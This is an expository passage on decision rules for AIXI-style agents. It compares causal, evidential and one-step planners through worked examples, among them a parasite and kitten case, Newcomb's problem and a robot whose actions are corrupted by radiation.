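The causal rule has no separate policy version. Everitt and colleagues prove that when an agent intervenes on its current action, also intervening on all later actions does not change the probability of the next percept. Later interventions cannot affect an earlier percept or provide evidence about it.

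Even the causal agent treats its past actions as evidence, because it uses $\mu(s\mid h)$ for the hidden state and $h$ includes those actions. Under the Bayesian control rule, by contrast, an agent's own actions never count as evidence. Treating past actions as evidence is safe only if $\mu$ describes the agent's behaviour correctly. A learner that wrongly believed its own picks tracked the prize would fall back into self-delusion one step later.

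The causal rule also needs more information than the others. An evidential agent uses only the probabilities of actions and percepts, while a causal agent must also know which uncertainty belongs to the hidden state. If a designer moves that uncertainty into chance events after the action, the causal agent starts to behave like the action-evidential one, even though the probabilities of all histories stay the same. Everitt and colleagues leave open how to decide which uncertainty belongs to the hidden state and which to later chance events.

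### The kitten and the doctor

In one of their examples, an agent has a 50 per cent chance of carrying a parasite. It can see a doctor, which removes any infection but loses it 4 points. If the agent doesn't see the doctor and is infected, it falls sick at once with probability 0.8 and otherwise meets a kitten first. If it is healthy, it always meets the kitten. The agent gains 1 point for petting the kitten and loses 10 for falling sick. The parasite makes its hosts fond of cats, so an infected agent pets the kitten with probability 0.8 and a healthy one with probability 0.2.

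Leike and Everitt published a notebook that calculates the value of each plan:

| Plan | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| See the doctor | −4.00 | −4.00 | −4.00 |
| Skip the doctor, pet the kitten | −6.07 | −6.89 | −4.40 |
| Skip the doctor, leave the kitten alone | −4.29 | −3.55 | −5.00 |

The action-evidential and causal agents see the doctor, but the policy-evidential agent does not. The causal agent would pet a kitten if it met one, because petting does not cause the infection. Both evidential agents would leave the kitten alone, because petting it would be evidence that they are infected.

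The figure of −4.29 is the sum of two terms. An agent that skips the doctor falls sick at once with probability 0.4, which contributes −4. With probability 0.6 it meets the kitten, and if it leaves the kitten alone, its chance of being infected is then 1 in 21, which contributes another −0.29.

The policy-evidential agent counts its plan to leave the kitten alone as evidence before it has met any kitten. This lowers its estimated chance of falling sick from 40 to 32 per cent and makes the doctor seem too expensive. But the plan does not cure an infected agent. If half of such agents carry the parasite, those that skip the doctor and leave the kitten alone average −5, one point worse than those that pay for treatment.

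The result also depends on the notebook giving every history two actions. An agent that falls sick at once still takes a second, meaningless action, with probability 1/2 for each option. The policy specifies one of these options, so requiring the action to match the policy halves the weight of the histories in which the agent falls sick at once. Without the meaningless action, the plan's value would be −5.12 and the policy-evidential agent would see the doctor too.

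Everitt and colleagues instead describe the agent as updating on the fact that it would leave a kitten alone if it met one. If the agent did update on that fact, the probability of infection would fall from 50 to 20 per cent and the plan would have a value of −2.00, so the agent would again skip the doctor. The formula conditions on the agent's actions matching the policy, and an infected agent that never meets a kitten has no chance to break it. "Conditioning on my policy" can therefore mean conditioning on what the agent would do or on what it actually does, with different consequences.

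The formula can distort beliefs even about a fair coin. Suppose the agent expects to take the best action with probability 0.9 after heads and 0.1 after tails. Conditioning on a policy that takes the best action in both cases raises the probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.9. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent can't exploit this by planning foolish actions after unwelcome percepts, because it would not carry them out when the time came. But the distortion remains when the improbable action is the best one.

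### Paying to avoid information

In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box holds \$1,000 and an opaque box holds either \$1 million or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has filled the opaque box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone. Everitt and colleagues add an earlier step in which the agent may look inside the opaque box for free.

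With a 1 per cent error rate, the action-evidential agent values not looking and taking one box at \$990,000. If it looks, it will take both boxes whatever it sees, because taking the extra \$1,000 is then no longer evidence that the other box is empty. It values this plan at \$501,000, so it would pay up to \$489,000 to avoid looking. For an agent like AIXI, free information that changes nothing else never has negative value, because the agent can ignore it. An evidential agent cannot ignore it here, because taking one box is evidence that the box is full only while the contents are unknown.

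Looking and then taking one box also has a policy-evidential value of \$990,000, but the agent would not carry out this plan. After seeing the million, it would prefer \$1,001,000 to \$1,000,000, so the plan fails the requirement that the agent still wants the planned action when it is time to act. The causal agent takes both boxes whether or not it looks, and is indifferent to looking.

### A rule that chooses only the next action

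Wyeth proposes a fourth rule. It uses a single joint distribution $\xi$ over actions and percepts, and chooses

$$a_t=\arg\max_a\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\gamma_t r_t+\gamma_{t+1}r_{t+1}+\cdots\,\big|\,h,a\big]$$

This is a one-step planner, equivalent to the $k=1$ case of the planners Meulemans and colleagues define. The agent conditions on its next action and uses $\xi$ to predict the rest. Wyeth finds this more natural for an agent that is already uncertain about its later actions. One-step planning also avoids assuming that the agent will control those actions.

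| Rule | Is the current action evidence? | Are planned later actions evidence? | How later actions enter the calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Not while choosing | No | Chosen |
| Action-evidential | Yes | No | Chosen |
| Policy-evidential | Yes | Yes | Chosen |
| One-step evidential | Yes | It plans none | Predicted |

With the same beliefs about kittens, the one-step planner values skipping the doctor at −4.82 because it expects to pet the kitten some of the time, so it sees the doctor. It is indifferent to looking into Newcomb's box, since the model predicts the same later choices either way and values both options at \$500,500. If it learned from experience that it takes both boxes after looking, its estimates would change.

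Only the policy-evidential agent updates on actions it has planned but not taken. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) defines Joint AIXI, which predicts actions and percepts with one universal distribution and plans many steps ahead. Joint AIXI follows the action-evidential rule, because its probability for the next percept is $\xi(e_t\mid h,a_t)$, which includes no action after $a_t$. When it imagines a later step, it conditions on the actions up to that step but does not revise its predictions of earlier percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call it "somewhat short-sighted" for this reason. They also mention an older definition of Hutter's that can be read as an attempt to update on intended actions in advance. According to an unpublished result of theirs, that definition does not satisfy the conditions for an environment.

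### When the agent's actions are altered

Nate Soares described a box of prizes that destroys itself if it detects heat from an agent's computations. He argued that AIXI could not understand this danger because it doesn't represent itself as running on hardware. Wyeth finds the example weak, since a program that approximates AIXI and controls its own computation could learn that heavy computation happens before the prizes are destroyed. The problem is harder when heat or radiation changes the agent's decisions, because AIXI plans its decisions and does not predict them.

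Samuel Alexander suggested the example of a robot that cleans up a nuclear site, where radiation can flip bits in its memory. Suppose the robot can stay outside a radioactive room for a reward of 0.4, or enter it. Inside, cleaning gives a reward of 1 and breaking equipment gives 0. The robot always intends to clean, but with probability $c$ the radiation makes it break something instead. The average reward for entering is $1-c$, so the robot should enter only if $c$ is below 0.6.

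Let $c$ be 0.8. A sequential planner whose history records the executed actions correctly learns that cleaning always pays 1 and breaking always pays 0. It enters, planning to clean and expecting a reward of 1. When it breaks something instead, the history records only that it took a bad action, so it plans to clean next time. It keeps entering and averages a reward of 0.2.

The on-policy convergence theorem does not prevent this, because it concerns the policy that produces the history, and here that policy includes the effects of radiation. AIXI instead evaluates the policy it would follow if nothing interfered.

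A one-step planner with the same history learns that it cleans on only one visit in five, so it values entering at 0.2 and stays outside. Its self-model's predictions include the actions it has failed to control.

Its caution can also be mistaken. Suppose its self-model, like the swimmer's, starts with equal weight on every probability of acting as intended. The first estimate is 1/2, so the robot enters. If the radiation alters its action on that visit, the estimate falls to 1/3, and the robot never enters again. With $c=0.1$, this happens to at least one robot in ten, although entering would have been worth 0.9.

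Wyeth gives two conditions under which the one-step planner learns the right values. The environment, the policy and the corruption must all be computable by programs with a reflective oracle, and the corruption must give every action some fixed minimum chance of occurring, which works like forced exploration. Wyeth also distinguishes noisy situations, where a small random error sometimes replaces the chosen action, from situations where the choice has no effect. In noisy situations, the planner takes the action that is best given that later errors may occur. When the choice has no effect, all actions are equally good.

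### Recording what the agent intended

A sequential planner can deal with the radiation if its history contains the actions it would have chosen instead of the ones executed. Wyeth and Hutter devised a version of AIXI that works out these past choices again at every step and puts them in its history. Wyeth calls it hardened AIXI, after the practice of hardening electronics against radiation.

The change turns corruption into a fact about the environment. Let $f(a'\mid a)$ be the probability that the robot executes $a'$ when it intends $a$. From the robot's point of view, its intentions then meet the environment

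$$\mu_f(e\mid h,a)=\sum_{a'}f(a'\mid a)\,\mu(e\mid h,a')$$

An agent with corrupted actions in $\mu$ receives percepts with the same probabilities as an agent with reliable actions in $\mu_f$. AIXI's usual methods therefore apply, and the agent can learn $\mu_f$ like any other environment. In the room, its history records an intention to clean on every visit and a reward on one visit in five.

| Planner | What it learns from many visits with $c=0.8$ | Value it gives to entering |
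|---|---|---|
| Sequential, with executed actions | Cleaning always pays | 1 |
| One-step, with executed actions | It cleans on one visit in five | 0.2 |
| Sequential, with recomputed intentions | Intending to clean pays on one visit in five | 0.2 |

The last two planners agree here, but they would differ if the radiation always swapped the two actions. The one-step planner would learn that it breaks things in the room, so it would stay outside and earn 0.4. Hardened AIXI can learn to intend to break things, which the radiation turns into cleaning, so it earns 1. Wyeth considers the one-step planner's answer fairly reasonable, because a decision theory should identify the action an agent wants if it has control.

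An agent that recomputes its intentions must break ties between equally good actions in a fixed way, or it can't tell afterwards which one it chose. It must also repeat all its earlier decisions, each of which depends on those before it. If a practical program's computing power had increased over time, it might recompute better actions than the ones it actually chose and mistake its old errors for corruption.

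### The self-trust argument

A one-step planner would lose little by predicting its later actions if it could rely on choosing them well. If it knows the environment and correctly predicts its own behaviour at every possible history, then choosing the best next action at each one makes its whole policy optimal. Wyeth tried to show that near-certainty is enough: "If you are locally optimizing and expect to continue, you are nearly globally optimal."

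Let $\psi$ be a deterministic environment and $\pi_S$ the one-step planner's own policy. One of the agent's hypotheses, $\psi^{\pi_S}$, is that it lives in $\psi$ and follows $\pi_S$. Wyeth claims, as a theorem, that for any $\varepsilon$ there is a $\delta$ such that, if this hypothesis has weight at least $1-\delta$, the agent's value is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum.

The proof first compares the agent's estimate for an action with the true value of taking that action and then following $\pi_S$:

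$$Q_{\xi}(a)\ \ge\ Q^{\pi_S}_{\psi}(a)-\delta$$

The reasoning is that only a share $\delta$ of the agent's beliefs can be wrong, and values lie between 0 and 1. The next step replaces the value of following $\pi_S$ with the value of the best action at that point, allowing for another small error:

$$V^{\pi_S}_{\psi}(h)\ \ge\ \max_{a}Q^{\pi_S}_{\psi}(h,a)-\text{a small error}$$

Repeating this for $T$ steps, until less than $\varepsilon$ of the discount remains, would produce a chain of maxima like the one in AIXI's formula. The total error would be at most $\varepsilon+T\delta$. With $\gamma=0.9$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.0001$, $T$ is about 44 and the bound is about 0.014.

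Wyeth later marked the theorem as broken because the proof fails at the expansion into maxima. The expansion includes histories that follow actions $\pi_S$ would not take, and the agent may badly underestimate its prospects in those histories. An action that $\pi_S$ never takes is strong evidence that the agent does not follow $\pi_S$. After such an action, the agent is no longer confident that it will follow $\pi_S$, and it is not guaranteed to choose well.

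The swimmer shows how complete this failure can be. Suppose the agent gives 99 per cent weight to the hypothesis that it follows its own rule, and 1 per cent to the hypothesis that it jumps and sinks. Staying pays 0.6, swimming 1 and sinking 0. Two outcomes are then consistent:

- If the agent's rule is to jump and swim, both hypotheses predict the jump and their weights stay the same. Jumping is worth 0.99, so the agent jumps.
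- If its rule is to stay, only the sinking hypothesis predicts a jump. Conditioning on the jump therefore makes sinking certain. Jumping is worth 0, so the agent stays and misses 0.4 in every round.

Raising the 99 per cent to 99.9999 does not help, because conditioning on the jump removes all of that weight. The proof's first inequality also fails here. The agent values the jump at 0, although if it were in the water, it would swim and get 1.

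A planner that left its weights unchanged while considering the jump would keep its 99 per cent confidence and jump. Wyeth and colleagues describe Self-AIXI as a one-step causal planner if it works this way. Leaving the weights unchanged does not repair the general proof, because in a longer problem the unexpected action would soon enter the history and count as evidence about the agent's policy.

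Wyeth suggests that "cooperative oracles" might allow a repair. When several answers are consistent, a reflective oracle has to select one, and a cooperative oracle would select one that benefits the agent. In the swimmer's case, it would have to select the answer in which the agent jumps. Nobody has shown that this works in general. No title on Wyeth's list of posts up to August 2026 mentions a repair, though a post on another subject could contain one.

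The argument does hold for an agent that knows $\psi$ and has a separate self-model that matches $\pi_S$ at every history, including histories the agent never visits. But such an agent already knows it would swim.

### What each kind of planning relies on

Each advantage of one-step or sequential planning depends on an assumption:

| | Which planner does better | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | One-step | It can estimate the value of its own behaviour cheaply |
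| Willingness to experiment | Sequential | It will use what it learns |
| Trust in later actions | Sequential | It will still want to carry out its plan, and will be able to |
| Robustness to losing control | One-step | Its self-model has learned when it loses control |

An agent that chooses only its next action and predicts its later ones still faces as many possible futures as one that plans every action. With two actions and two percepts at each step, there are about 3 × 10²⁶ paths over 44 steps, and computing an exact average over them takes as long as an exact search. Sampling makes the average much faster to estimate. If total discounted reward lies between 0 and 1, 10,000 futures drawn from the agent's predictions estimate its average with a typical error of at most 0.005, however many paths exist. A maximum is harder to estimate because the planner has to find the best action at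 every branch. Kim and Lee's agent AIQI predicts the return directly, so it doesn't need to sample futures. Both methods estimate the return from the behaviour the agent predicts, which may be far from the best it could do.

A one-step planner also undervalues experiments when it predicts that it probably won't use the results. AIXI, which plans sequentially, assumes that it will use them. This gives it an advantage as long as the assumption is true, but a robot that plans an experiment inside the radioactive room may be unable to act on the result.

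An agent can be wrong to trust its later actions even when nothing interferes with it. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent with a sliding horizon, which always looks the same number of steps ahead, may abandon its own plans. Suppose an agent can collect a prize once, and the prize is worth 1 point at step 1 and grows by 1 point per step. The agent counts only the reward of the current step and the next. At step 10 it can have 10 points now or 11 at the next step, so it plans to wait and then collect. At step 11 it faces the same kind of choice and waits again, so it never collects the prize.

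A one-step planner with the same short horizon does better, because it predicts its own procrastination. If it begins with an even chance of collecting, the two options are tied at step 1. If it waits, it then predicts only a 1/3 chance of collecting at the next step. At step 2, waiting is therefore worth 3 × 1/3 = 1 point and collecting is worth 2, so it collects. A sequential planner avoids the problem if it has a fixed last step or uses geometric discounting, because its later preferences then agree with its earlier ones.

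The one-step planner's advantage when it loses control depends on its surviving the first alterations and learning from them. If one visit to the room would destroy the robot, it can't update its self-model from that visit, so it can predict the danger only from its prior or from milder incidents elsewhere.

### Choosing a few actions and predicting the rest

The planners of Meulemans and colleagues choose $k$ actions and predict the later ones, which suggests a compromise between the two kinds of planning. But the swimmer and the robot face nearly the same decision. Each can take a safe payment or enter a place where one action pays 1 and another pays 0. Adding a second planned action solves the swimmer's problem and creates the robot's:

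| Actions the agent chooses | Swimmer, with 0.6 for staying | Robot, with $c=0.8$ and 0.4 for staying out |
|---|---|---|
| One | Stays and gets 0.6, though it could get 1 | Stays out and gets 0.4, the best available |
| Two | Swims and gets 1, the best available | Enters and averages 0.2 |

The swimmer is wrong to doubt its next action, but the robot is right to. No fixed $k$ can distinguish the two cases, because $k$ sets how many actions the agent plans regardless of whether the agent controls them. Increasing $k$ over time brings a one-step planner close to AIXI, but it also sends the robot back into the room. Wyeth sees an inherent trade-off, because an agent that trusts itself by planning ahead cannot reason about the corruption of its actions.

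That trade-off applies to planners that choose executed actions. An agent can instead choose its intentions at every step and average over what happens to them. If it loses control with probability $c$ at some step, and then executes action $a$ with probability $g(a)$, the value at that step is

$$(1-c)\,\max_a Q(a)+c\sum_a g(a)\,Q(a)$$

When $c$ is 0, this calculation is ordinary sequential planning, and when $c$ is 1, the agent only predicts. Hardened AIXI does it once it has learned how the corruption works. The swimmer, with $c=0$, values jumping at 1, the robot, with $c=0.8$, values entering at 0.2, and both choose correctly. The agent must still do most of the computation of a full search and be able to reconstruct its intentions. It also treats those intentions as inputs, so it loses any evidence about the environment that its own choices could have provided.

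Kim and Lee's version of Self-AIXI, whose occasional random actions correct the swimmer's doubt, also handles the robot with less computation. The robot that gave up after one unlucky visit eventually enters by accident. If it then acts as intended, its estimate rises from 1/3 to 1/2, which is high enough for it to enter again. If $c$ is 0.8, the robot may return for a few visits, but further failures lower its estimate again. After that, if it takes a random action once in 1,000 steps and has two options, it enters by accident about once in 2,000 rounds, which reduces its average reward by about 0.0001 per round. The loss is much larger if the radiation can destroy the robot.
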